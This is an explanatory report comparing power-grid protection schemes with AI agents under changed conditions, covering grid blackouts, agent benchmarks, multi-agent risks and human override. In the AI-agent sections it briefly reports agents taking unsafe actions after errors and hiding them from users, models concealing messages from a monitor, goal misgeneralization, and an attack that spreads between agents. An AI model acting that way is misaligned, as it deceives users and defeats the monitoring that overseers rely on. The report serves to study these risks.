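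Exemptions limit what the requirements can do. WECC's regular review had left out the two schemes of 2011 because they were classed as local area protection or Safety Nets. Vaiman and colleagues counted 62% of the western region's schemes as local area protection and 7% as Safety Nets.

### European and Nordic practice

The European guidelines focus more on the consequences of a failure than on its cause. In 2012 ENTSO-E recommended two limits on those consequences. If a scheme operates when nothing has happened, the grid should be no worse off than after a normal contingency, such as the loss of one line. If a scheme malfunctions during the event it was built for, the result should be no worse than an exceptional contingency, which may overload equipment in one region but must not make the grid unstable.

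The first limit is stricter than NERC's test because it doesn't depend on how many components have to fail. Opening five lines at once and cutting off 3,400 MW would exceed it. But ENTSO-E did not write these limits for schemes that serve as a last defence against collapse, and the San Onofre scheme would probably have counted as one. That classification might have exempted it from the stricter rules, as in the western United States.

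ENTSO-E also recommended duplicating important components, sharing models and settings with neighbouring operators whose grids a scheme could affect, and updating a list of active schemes every two years. These were proposals for future grid codes, whereas NERC's standards are binding.

Thirteen years later, Malmer and colleagues still found limited coordination between countries. They surveyed the five Nordic transmission operators and two owners of regional grids in Sweden. All seven automatically shed load when frequency falls, but only one or two use most other combinations of a problem and an automatic response. Sweden's Svenska kraftnät uses 17 different combinations, including several against abnormal voltage, which reflects a lack of voltage support in the south of the country. Norway's large number of schemes may reflect a weaker, more spread-out grid. Malmer and colleagues counted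 all the measurements and actions directed at one problem as a single scheme, so their totals may not be comparable with NERC's.

Malmer and colleagues estimate the value of remedial actions by adding up the gains hour by hour. Between 5 and 6 p.m. on November 6, 2024, these actions added 250 MW of capacity at one bottleneck in northern Norway. Each extra megawatt was worth €29.30, so the actions were worth at least €7,300 in that hour. Norway accounted for at least €10 million of the two-month Nordic total of €11.5 million. Malmer and colleagues give no matching figure for failures or needless operations, so the Nordic data give a value for B in the formula above but not for q, D or u.

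## Conditions the designers did not foresee: schemes and AI agents compared

A scheme's chance of failure, q in the formulas above, depends on the grid as well as the equipment, because grid conditions can depart from those its designers studied. In each of the five disturbances, a different condition had changed.

| Case | Assumption behind the design | What was different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S Line scheme, 2011 | All power on the line passes through one transformer | The protected equipment |
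| Remedial action scheme, 2017 | The reported switch position is true | One input, which was false |
| Portland scheme, 2018 | Only a failure of the Moorabool lines produces the three readings together | The behaviour of the surrounding grid |
| Load shedding in Chile, 2025 | Opening a feeder removes demand | The effect of the action |
| Load shedding in Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Frequency falls because of a shortage that shedding can correct | The kind of failure |

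As far as the investigations show, these schemes acted on accurate readings in every case except 2017, so equipment tests would mostly have found nothing to repair. The people in charge also knew about several of the changes but had not worked out what each one meant for the scheme. IID had installed the second transformer itself, the battery in South Australia was no secret, and Chile's coordinator had told owners that load shedding should disconnect only demand.

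### The machine-learning counterparts

Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it acts. Let x be the system's inputs and y the right action. The training data follow a joint distribution P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), where P(x) is how often each input occurs and P(y | x) is how likely each action is to be right, given that input. Three kinds of trouble then have exact definitions:

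- Changed inputs (covariate shift): P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. The system meets inputs that were rare or absent in training, although the right response to each is the same as before.
- A changed relation (concept shift): P(y | x) changes, so a familiar input now calls for a different action.
- Corrupted inputs: the true input is x, but the system receives some other value x′.

With a learned proxy, the fault lies in what training taught the system to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. One agent could still solve the levels of a video game but no longer went after the coins it had learned to collect. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), this requires either training conditions that were too narrow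 or a proxy that matched the intended goal in training and diverged from it later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition beyond systems trained by reward. A model meets this definition if, when tested, it has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits some other goal.

The 2017 blackout closely resembles a failure caused by corrupted inputs, since the scheme received "open" when the switch was closed. It differs from many robustness tests mainly because they add random noise, whereas here a single wrong value persisted for hours.

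The Chilean case fits the category of a changed relation, because opening a feeder at the same frequency has less effect when the feeder's solar panels are generating. It fits only loosely, since the relation changed daily with the sun, whereas the textbook case is a lasting change after training.

The S Line case is also an example of a changed relation, because the same line flow meant a smaller transformer load once there were two transformers. It also resembles a proxy that stopped tracking what it stood for, but engineers had chosen this proxy and written it down, while a learned proxy can form without anyone knowing. The scheme could only trip certain generators and one line, whereas an AI agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can do much more damage.

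The Australian case counts as changed inputs if the inputs are the state of the whole grid. The right action in each state was the same as ever, but a state the designers had not planned for occurred. The Portland scheme, however, had only its own readings, and a real failure of the Moorabool lines could have produced the same ones. Judged by those readings alone, the relation between the inputs and the right action had changed.

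The blackout in Spain and Portugal fits the definitions above worst, because they assume that one of the system's available actions is right. As in Australia, falling frequency was a familiar reading, but the grid was in an unfamiliar state. In this case, neither shedding load nor blocking the shedding would have prevented the blackout.

### Learned controllers on unfamiliar grids

Researchers have built learned systems to do some of the jobs of relays and grid operators, and have tested them in simulation on conditions absent from their training. In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova trained neural networks to relieve overloaded lines by switching equipment between two connection points inside a substation. The networks learned to copy slower programs that simulate the possible actions and pick the best one. They were trained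 on a 14-substation test grid, both complete and with any one of six lines missing, and then tested with one of two other lines removed.

A plain network chose the same action as the program it copied 77% of the time on familiar layouts but only 35% on unfamiliar ones. A graph network, whose structure follows the grid's connections, fell only from 79% to 65%. The share of simulated days on which the grid kept running changed much less:

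| Controller | Random outages of familiar lines | Random outages of unfamiliar lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes no action | 47% | 54% |
| Plain network | 86% | 84% |
| Graph network | 88% | 88% |
| Graph network, with each action simulated first | 91% | 91% |
| Graph network trained on the unfamiliar outages | Not tested | 93% |

De Jong and colleagues suggest that a wrong choice often did no harm because several actions would have worked. Another reason is that the unfamiliar setting was probably easier, since the first row shows that even a controller that did nothing survived more often there. The last row is therefore a fairer measure. By that measure, unfamiliarity lowered the graph network's performance by about five percentage points without the simulation check.

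Learned fault detectors can fail more sharply than an ordinary overcurrent threshold when conditions change. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, using for each test the learned model that did best on data like its training data. The tests changed the operating conditions and faults but kept the grid's layout. Detectors were scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on windows with and without a fault, so a detector that always reports a fault scores 0.50. On one grid the threshold scored 0.92 and the selected model 0.50, because the model reported a fault almost all the time.

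This does not show that fixed rules are generally better, and Oelhaf and colleagues do not claim that they are. When the selected model worked directly on the current and voltage waveforms, it usually stayed accurate. Most networks of this kind also scored 0.87 to 0.98 on grids they were not trained on. However, those trained at 345 kV with measurements from only one end of a line scored about 0.50 on every lower-voltage grid.

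A single score can also hide a change in the kind of error. Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, trained a simple network on the readings of one relay and tested it at each of seven others on the same small grid. They repeated this for all eight relays. About 68% of the test windows contained a fault, so their average error rates imply roughly these results for 1,000 windows:

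| | At the relay used for training | At another relay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms | 28 | 109 |
| Missed faults | 271 | 216 |
| F1 score, a common combined measure | 0.730 | 0.734 |

The false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 34% of healthy windows, but the combined score barely changed because the detector also missed fewer faults. In relay terms, it gained dependability but lost security. Even at its own relay, the detector would be unusable without further safeguards, because it classifies a new window every five milliseconds.

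### A written rule and a learned policy

An engineer can read a scheme's rule, work out which breakers it will open and simulate the result. The 2011 inquiry did this for the San Onofre scheme and found the level of demand above which an accidental operation was likely to black out San Diego. An engineer cannot find such a condition by reading a neural network's weights, and can test the network only on conditions they think of.

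Reading the designers' instructions to a learning system isn't enough to predict how it will behave either. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Distribution-Grid Protection*, Oelhaf, Luce and colleagues (2026) trained a relay with a reward of 5 points for a correct trip and a penalty of 100 for an unneeded one, which should strongly favour security, meaning the avoidance of unneeded trips. In 214 simulated faults, the relay tripped the correct line first 98% of the time. But it also tripped in eight of 11 harmless events, including equipment switching.

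Lowering the penalty to 10 or raising it to 200 changed no decisions. The training data contained no trips before a fault or during a harmless event, so the penalty never took effect in training. With only 11 harmless events, the true rate of needless trips is uncertain, somewhere between 43% and 90%. The test used the same grid as the training, so an unfamiliar layout does not explain the needless trips.

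A written rule is an advantage only if someone compares it with the present grid. Nothing in the S Line scheme's rule showed that the equipment around the scheme had changed.

A relay also cannot detect such a change, whereas a capable AI agent can consult documentation, take another measurement and change its plan. With access to the right readings, an agent might have found that the transformer the S Line scheme was meant to protect was not overloaded.

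But it would have had only about three seconds to do so. In the experiments described below, agents work through a task in steps and need extra steps when something has changed. They are therefore more like the operators and planning engineers in the five cases than the relays, and the comparison does not apply to protection that must act within a second.

### AI agents in changed environments

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents cope when an assumption behind a successful strategy no longer holds. The agents used a command line for tasks such as processing files. For each task, an automated procedure listed the assumptions behind a successful attempt, such as being able to write to a certain folder, then changed the environment so that one of them was false. The instructions and the test of success stayed the same, and nobody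 told the agent about the change. The researchers kept only altered tasks that a strong model could still solve.

The changes affected what the agent could observe, how it could act, what it was allowed to do, or how the environment responded. A change in what the agent could observe resembles the false switch position of 2017, and a change in how the environment responded resembles the feeders in Chile that no longer relieved the shortage.

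| Task set | Pairs of tasks | Average success, original | Average success, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84% | 53% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 64% | 38% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56% | 40% |

All seven models did worse on the altered tasks in every set, and success on the original tasks did not reliably predict the size of the drop. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini scored 94% and Kimi-2.6 scored 93% before the change, but they scored 62% and 75% after it. When Singh and colleagues described the change in the instructions, the agents recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance. Most of the difficulty was therefore in finding out what had changed and revising a plan already under way.

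Singh and colleagues selected changes that would defeat a known solution, so the drop doesn't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) imitated more ordinary changes in *MCPEvol-Bench*. They studied how developers revise software tools for AI agents, then applied the same kinds of revision to 123 tool servers, which are programs that each offer an agent a set of tools. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with the old and new versions. Task-completion scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools did much more harm than removing redundant ones, which did almost none.

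### Whether agents notice, and whether they stop

To find out where agents went wrong, Singh and colleagues had a language model label each step of the attempts on the first task set. Two models recognised that something was unusual equally often but differed in what they did next:

| Share of attempts on altered tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognised the change | 81% | 80% |
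| Diagnosed its cause | 79% | 55% |
| Revised the strategy | 78% | 47% |
| Completed the task | 75% | 36% |

Weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels and was also one of the models tested, so small differences mean little. But the completion rates, which don't depend on the labels, differ just as widely.

Agents can also find important information and not use it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) tested agents in environments that contained unexpected solutions to their tasks. On Terminal-Bench, agents found the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50% of cases. Some restraint may be reasonable when an agent finds an answer it did not ask for.

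Sometimes an agent should stop or ask instead of completing its task. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents know when to do this. In each pair, the agent should act on one task but not on the other, which differs in a single respect, such as a missing detail or a failed tool. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that chooses at random gets at most a quarter right.

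Across 17 models, agents acted correctly in 81% of the tasks that called for action. When they should have held back, they correctly refused or asked for clarification in 59% of runs. In a further 18% of those runs, they took no harmful action but did not explain the problem. In some tasks, the problem appeared only after work had begun, and in 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received a result that showed it.

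The hardest problem was conflicting evidence, for example when a file's version was 2024 in its own record but 2025 in a registry. On average, models got 28% of these pairs right, barely above chance. In 2017, the registered switch position similarly conflicted with the current on Line A. The easiest problem was a lack of suitable tools, where models got 67% of pairs right. This problem most closely resembles the load shedding in Spain and Portugal, where no available action would have worked.

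Some agents go beyond carrying on after an error and behave unsafely. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman et al., 2026) exposed agents to ordinary errors, such as missing files, and found unsafe behaviour in 65% of 2,000 runs. In about half of those unsafe runs, the agents did not report the behaviour to the user.

Stronger models have come out since these tests, but being better at tasks may not make a model more restrained. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that newer Claude models held back correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 percentage points, as did newer Gemini models, by 22. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting than their predecessors but worse at holding back. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that held back correctly more often than it acted correctly (79% against 77%).

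Holding back also has different consequences on a grid. Pausing to ask a question delays most office tasks, but a remedial action scheme that waits for an answer has failed to act. The 2017 scheme caused damage because it did not act.

### Measures that carry over

A stated design envelope is the easiest measure to transfer. It would include the direction of flow on each feeder for load shedding, and an agent's tools and their versions, its permissions and the expected effect of each action. People who write such lists tend to leave out what they take for granted. Singh and colleagues' procedure for finding assumptions in successful attempts could help, though it can only find assumptions that those attempts relied on.

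Checking that conditions lie within the envelope is harder. A general alarm for unusual inputs will miss a changed relation, because the inputs look normal. It may also work poorly for changed inputs. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues measured how differently their networks represented readings from different relays, and found no consistent link between that difference and the error rate. Larger differences went with somewhat fewer false alarms.

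False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose one task in 20 lies outside an agent's envelope, and a check stops 80% of those tasks and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 tasks, the check would correctly stop 40 and needlessly stop 95.

A check on one assumption can be simpler and more reliable. Examples are the current check that the 2017 scheme lacked and the measurement of feeder flows in Chile. Each check needs a measurement that the scheme does not already use to decide.

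A controller can also simulate an action before taking it, as de Jong and colleagues did. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a similar check on a small simulated grid. After a forced line outage, an ordinary learned controller kept the grid running for about 50 of 200 steps. A controller that separated planning from execution and simulated each action first kept it running for all 200. The study was small, with 20 test runs per controller.

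Malik argues that such a check works regardless of the conditions in training. But it still depends on the simulation, which is also designed for a limited range of conditions. Malik's check looked for overloaded lines and for parts of the grid that had become separated, but not for high voltage, so it could have approved actions that made matters worse in Spain.

The third measure is to re-evaluate a system when its surroundings change. The five-year interval used for remedial action schemes would be far too long for AI agents. Liu, Hu and colleagues examined 515 tool servers and found that developers had modified or withdrawn 55% of the original tools by the latest version. In a separate sample of servers that agents reach over the internet, the working share fell from 73% to 52% in 12 weeks. A change to a tool should therefore prompt a new test. Additions and modifications should come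 first because they did the most harm.

Developers can also use training to widen the range of conditions an agent can handle. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, only on ordinary tasks, it solved 57% of the original test tasks but 11% of the altered ones. When half of its training tasks had altered environments, it solved 56% to 60% of the originals and 28% to 30% of the altered ones. However, the same procedure generated the alterations for training and testing, so the gain may be smaller for kinds of changes that nobody thought to include.

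## Automatic systems that act on each other

Some of the conditions that a scheme's designers fail to foresee come from other automatic systems. In the five disturbances, systems that mostly followed their settings combined badly in four ways:

- In California in 2011, the S Line scheme tripped generators that San Diego needed, which kept the current on Path 44 above the San Onofre scheme's threshold until that scheme's timer ran out.
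- In Australia in 2018, the controller of the Basslink cable relieved the mainland's shortage by drawing more power from Tasmania, where another scheme then disconnected industrial customers.
- In Spain in 2025, relays at many power stations had similarly small margins against high voltage, so the stations tripped within seconds of each other.
- In northeastern North America in 2017, one false switch position tripped a healthy line and also stopped the remedial action scheme from detecting the loss.

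Testing each system on its own can miss such combinations. In 2017, the line was lost and the scheme failed to detect the loss. Either fault alone would have been tolerable, so each looks acceptable to an engineer who assumes that everything else works.

### Counting the combinations

Rangarajan and Roald note that engineers already run many simulations to check that a new scheme does not interact badly with existing ones. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of schemes, because n schemes form n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs. Vaiman and colleagues counted over 190 schemes in the western North American grid in 2013. Henneberg, Paull and Nuthalapati (2017), in *Introduction to Remedial Action Schemes (RAS) in the West*, put the number at about 279 four years later.

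| | 2013 | September 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schemes | 190 | 279 |
| Pairs | 17,955 | 38,781 |
| Pairs, counting which scheme acts first | 35,910 | 77,562 |
| Groups of three | 1,125,180 | 3,580,779 |

The set of schemes has kept changing since then. WECC's *Remedial Action Scheme Review Subcommittee Meeting Agenda* (2025), for a July meeting, lists a new scheme, a retirement and several modifications. WECC's March 2026 agenda (WECC, 2026) includes a temporary scheme in California and a change to IID's scheme at the El Centro switching station to add a new power plant.

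Most pairs of schemes are too far apart to affect each other. *Remedial Action Schemes (RAS) to Quickly and Affordably Connect New Generation* (Levitt, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a presentation to FERC staff, recommends keeping schemes in separate zones of influence. If the 279 schemes fell into 31 zones of nine, only 1,116 pairs would need a joint test.

Real schemes don't divide so neatly. Lightning more than 1,000 km away caused the scheme at Heywood in Australia to operate. In the western North American grid, a scheme called WECC-1 monitors the lines between California and Oregon and can split the grid in two. On April 14, 2017, two of those lines were out for planned work when a third tripped, and WECC-1 immediately disconnected 1,300 MW of generation in the Pacific Northwest.

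Henneberg and colleagues also count 134 schemes that trip generation, which changes flows over a wide area, and 89 triggers that respond to current or power flow. That gives up to about 11,900 combinations in which one scheme's action could directly change the current or power flow that triggers another. The count excludes ordinary relays, batteries and generator controls, each of which contributed to at least one of the five disturbances.

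Computing time is probably not the main obstacle. At one minute per run, a thousand processors could simulate all 77,562 ordered pairs in 100 states of the grid in less than six days. But engineers would have to choose the 100 states, and the results would be only as good as the models. Australia had too few models in 2018. Vaiman and colleagues describe the consequences of combined actions on a stressed grid as "difficult to model, compute and understand".

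### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Software can fail in the same way even when one company owns every part. On October 19 and 20, 2025, a fault in a Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, disrupted services for about 14 and a half hours. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes ordinary automation, not AI.

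DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it through DNS, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. The machines behind DynamoDB change constantly, so AWS automated the updates to its DNS entries. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing which machines to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently in separate zones so updates could continue if one copy failed. Each copy checked for new plans and applied them to one DNS entry at a time.

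Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in place. After finishing, it deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied. On the night of October 19, one Enactor ran into unusually long delays.

| Delayed Enactor | Faster Enactor | DynamoDB's regional entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks that its plan is the newer one, and it is | Idle | Earlier plan |
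| Keeps retrying other entries | Applies a much newer plan to every entry | Newest plan |
| Reaches the regional entry and writes its old plan there | Starts deleting old plans | Old plan |
| | Deletes the old plan | Empty |

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time the entry lost all its addresses, and programs that looked it up could not connect. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that kept every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

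Each rule was sensible on its own. Checking once at the start is enough if applying a plan takes little time, and deleting old plans is safe if none of them is in use. The delay made both assumptions false at once. The race was possible only because AWS ran more than one Enactor, which it did to protect against another kind of failure.

Engineers restored the directory by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption went on for almost 12 more hours because other automatic systems had reacted to the failure. The program that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and must check in with it every few minutes to keep the lease. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring all night. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them all. There were so many that renewals timed out and went back into the queue, so the program made no progress. AWS had no established procedure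 for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new work and restarting some of the machines that ran the program, and by 5:28 it had all its leases back.

New servers could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, run health checks and take failing equipment out of service. With the settings missing, the checks alternately failed and passed, so healthy equipment kept dropping out and returning. This overloaded the health-check system and triggered an automatic failover that removed still more capacity. Engineers ended this stage at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the failover. As in Spain six months earlier, automatic protection had removed working equipment when the rest of the system most needed it.

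### Failures among AI agents

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures among AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate:

| Failure | Relation between the agents' goals | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miscoordination | The same | The agents choose incompatible actions | Two cars make way for an ambulance in opposite directions |
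| Conflict | Different | Another outcome would help some agents and hurt none | Agents exhaust a shared resource |
| Collusion | Competing | The agents cooperate where people want competition | Pricing programs keep petrol expensive |

Relays have no goals, so nothing the machines did in the five disturbances corresponds to conflict or collusion. What happened was closest to miscoordination, because every owner wanted the grid to stay up.

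The grid cases fit better with what Hammond and colleagues call risk factors, the mechanisms behind such failures. They name seven: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and security weaknesses. Their examples of destabilising dynamics include the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. In a harmless case from 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon's marketplace reacted to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook.

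In an experiment on miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Another model described each traffic scene to both copies, which then chose what to do. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Two copies without this training failed in two of 40.

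Each specialised copy could drive competently by its own country's rules. The researchers had trained the copies on incompatible rules, so the high failure rate is not surprising and doesn't show how often such mismatches arise in practice. They do arise between human organisations, though. The line that tripped in 2006 and split the European grid had different relay settings at its two ends.

In a second experiment, errors accumulated from one step to the next. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as for teenagers, and answered the questions from the latest version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the loss was steady, each rewrite lost only about 6% of the remaining correct answers, and a test of a single rewrite would have scored about 90%, which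 many users might accept.

Both experiments used models several generations old, and newer ones probably lose fewer facts per rewrite. Even so, an agent that preserves 99% of the facts in each rewrite would retain only about 82% after 20 rewrites.

### Identical errors from shared models

Few organisations can afford to train a leading AI model. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect many agents to run on a few similar models with overlapping training data, and to share those models' weaknesses. Engineers use the term "common-cause failures" for failures that share an origin.

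Such failures weaken the protection that voting gives. Suppose three agents check a decision and the majority wins. The chance that the majority is wrong is roughly

P = β × q + 3 × [(1 − β) × q]²

where

- q is the chance that any one agent is wrong;
- β is the share of each agent's errors that all three make together.

The first term covers shared errors and the second covers two agents that happen to be wrong independently. With q at 1%:

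| Share of errors in common (β) | Chance that the majority is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.51% |
| All | 1% |

If only a tenth of the errors are shared, the vote fails four times as often as it would with independent agents. If all of them are shared, the second and third agents add nothing. Three copies of one model may share nearly all their errors on some questions, though different instructions or information can make their errors less alike.

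Agents that act separately can also fail all at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of taking a harmful action on a given day. If their errors are independent, about ten will do so each day, and almost never more than 25. If they all share one error, none will act on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 will act on the other day. The average is the same, but a reserve large enough for 25 failures would not cover 1,000. The Australian solar farms that disconnected after exactly 600 seconds in 2018 created this kind of risk. AEMO warned in July 2026 that data centres may switch to their own backup power after ordinary voltage disturbances, so a group of them with similar settings could remove a large block of demand at once.

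Hammond and colleagues recommend using a variety of models as a remedy, but their driving experiment points to a drawback. The two copies with the same training nearly always cleared the path, while the two with different training usually did not. Variety reduces shared errors but makes mismatched conventions more likely, so it is better suited to agents that check each other's work than to agents that must coordinate their actions.

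### Whether communication solves the problem

The comparison with relays may be limited because agents can tell each other what they plan to do and negotiate. Some relays also communicate, like those at the two ends of the Chilean line, but they can exchange only the kinds of information their designers provided for.

Hammond and colleagues accept much of this reply. If agents share a goal and can communicate, one can announce its plan and the others can follow it, because none of them gains by lying. A single message might have prevented most of the failures in the driving experiment. In California, the San Onofre scheme's timer ran long enough that software agents could have worked out that San Diego needed the generators at La Rosita, but the S Line scheme tripped those generators much sooner.

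They would also have needed to know that the two schemes affected each other, which no organisation had studied in 2011. Hammond and colleagues make the same point about agents, which must recognise when to coordinate and on what, and may fail to do so in unfamiliar situations. The delayed Enactor at AWS had access to the information it needed, but it checked whether its plan was the newer one and didn't check again before writing.

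Agents that work for different owners may also have reasons to withhold information or mislead. A buyer's agent that reveals the highest price it will pay weakens its bargaining position. Hammond and colleagues argue that making agents more capable won't remove this problem, because it comes from their incentives.

Communication can also spread faults. Hammond and colleagues describe simulations by Gu and others (2024) in which one manipulated image, passed between agents in routine exchanges, took over a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubled at each step, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million. The image was a deliberate attack, but the rewritten articles show that honest mistakes can spread the same way.

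People may not be able to follow what agents tell each other. Motwani and others (2024) instructed models to hide messages in harmless-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, and GPT-3.5 18%. Because the models were following instructions, the result shows that they can hide messages but not that they tend to do so unprompted.

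Communication is therefore most useful to agents that share a goal, have time to exchange messages and know which of their actions affect each other. Many teams of agents within one company meet the first two conditions, but learning which actions affect each other takes the same kind of study that the grid schemes lacked.

### Remedies and their costs

Simulating the schemes together is the most direct way to find harmful combinations. Peak Reliability, which oversaw most of the western North American grid in 2017, included the region's schemes in the software that tested the grid's present state against possible losses. Testing the present state avoids having to guess future conditions, but the software needs accurate data on which schemes are working. Before the Wyoming blackout of 2025, one coordinator ran a study that treated a disarmed scheme as available.

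Developers of AI agents can test an exact copy of an agent, whereas grid operators often lack accurate models of power stations. Hammond and colleagues expect large populations of the most advanced agents to cost too much to simulate, and suggest training smaller models to stand in for them. But the smaller models may not reproduce the original agents' rare errors, which are the most important ones to find in testing.

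Staggered settings keep devices from acting all at once. If solar farms with a total output of 600 MW spread their disconnection evenly over a minute, the grid loses 10 MW each second and other generators have time to respond. Load shedding is also staggered, but this fails when frequency falls as fast as it did in San Diego in 2011. Developers can likewise introduce a new model to AI agents gradually, so that an error in it affects only some agents at first. The old and new versions then run side by side and may conflict, as the old and new plans did at AWS.

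In response to its outage, AWS is limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover, and it will slow incoming work when queues grow long. If each load balancer can remove only a set percentage of its capacity, the whole service can't lose a larger percentage than that. Such a limit would not have helped in Spain, where each power station disconnected only itself and the damage came from their combined loss. Rate limits also suit some tasks badly, such as remedial action schemes, where a limit low enough to make a mistaken operation harmless could also keep a correct one from working.

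The last remedy is to make one party responsible for the whole system. Vaiman and colleagues concluded from the 2011 blackout that the reliability coordinator should direct emergency actions, because it sees more of the grid than any one utility. North American rules now also require coordinators to review new schemes. A single owner is not enough to prevent a bad interaction, since AWS ran the Planner, the Enactors and everything that failed after them. But AWS could find the cause in 50 minutes, repair the directory in under three hours and then switch off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had fixed them. When agents belong to different companies, often no one has the access or the authority to do the same. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could partly make up for this in safety-critical areas by requiring monitoring, capping the number of agents that interact, or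 controlling when their models are updated.

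## How people stop, block or take over automatic systems

During the AWS outage, engineers repaired a directory entry by hand and later switched off a failover that was removing healthy equipment. Both actions count as an override, but the word covers four functions:

- blocking, which keeps a system from acting at all, such as disarming a scheme before maintenance or denying an AI agent permission to delete a file;
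- halting, which stops an action already under way;
- reversing, which undoes an action afterwards, such as reconnecting customers;
- taking over, in which a person does the system's job by hand.

An automatic system may let people intervene in some ways but not others. Nobody can stop a relay in the fraction of a second before its breaker opens, but operators can usually close the breaker again later.

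### Time available and time needed

How long a person needs to take over depends on what they already know. Bainbridge (1983) noted in *Ironies of Automation* that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

A prepared action takes much less time. On August 9, 2019, a disturbance on the British grid disrupted the Little Barford power station. According to the owner's account, published by ESO, then Britain's electricity system operator, staff tripped a gas turbine by hand 84 seconds after the first alarm because its steam pressure was too high. They had a clear reading and a recent example, since automatic controls had tripped the neighbouring turbine for high pressure 27 seconds earlier.

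| Function | Case | Time available | Time people need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking | San Onofre scheme, 2011 | 26 seconds after its timer started | 15 to 30 minutes to build a picture of the system |
| Halting | Load shedding in San Diego, 2011 | 1.3 seconds | 84 seconds for a prepared action, as at Little Barford |
| Reversing | Separation of South Australia, 2018 | No fixed limit | 24 minutes |
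| Taking over | Switching reactors in Spain, 2025 | 38 seconds | Minutes |
| Taking over | Disconnecting customers by hand in San Diego, 2011 | 26 seconds after the current passed the threshold | 2 to 2.5 minutes |

Some rows compare one case with a figure from another, so the table gives only orders of magnitude. The time available also depends on when people learn that they have to act. In San Diego, almost 11 minutes passed between the loss of the Arizona line and the separation, which would have been ample time if anyone had warned the utility's operators. People have the most time if they block a scheme in advance, since Edison could have switched off the San Onofre scheme on any day before the blackout.

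Bainbridge divides failures by speed. If a process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is good enough. If it fails faster than that, but not within seconds, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them. If it fails within a few seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic, whatever that costs. Bainbridge concludes that nobody should build the process if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

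Reversing an automatic action usually has no such deadline, but it needs coordination. After the British disturbance, the local network company UK Power Networks began reconnecting customers before ESO had asked it to. Ofgem, the energy regulator, found that this did no harm that day but could have jeopardised the recovery. Reconnecting customers before there is enough generation to supply them brings back the shortage that load shedding removed.

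### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge observes that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators the rest, usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Operators therefore get the cases that designers found hardest. Relays clear an ordinary short circuit before anyone in a control room can react, but operators in 2011 had to handle a combination of outages that nobody had studied.

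Operators are out of practice when they have to take over from an automatic system. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings around its target. A once-skilled operator who has since only watched may perform like a beginner. Taking over also requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

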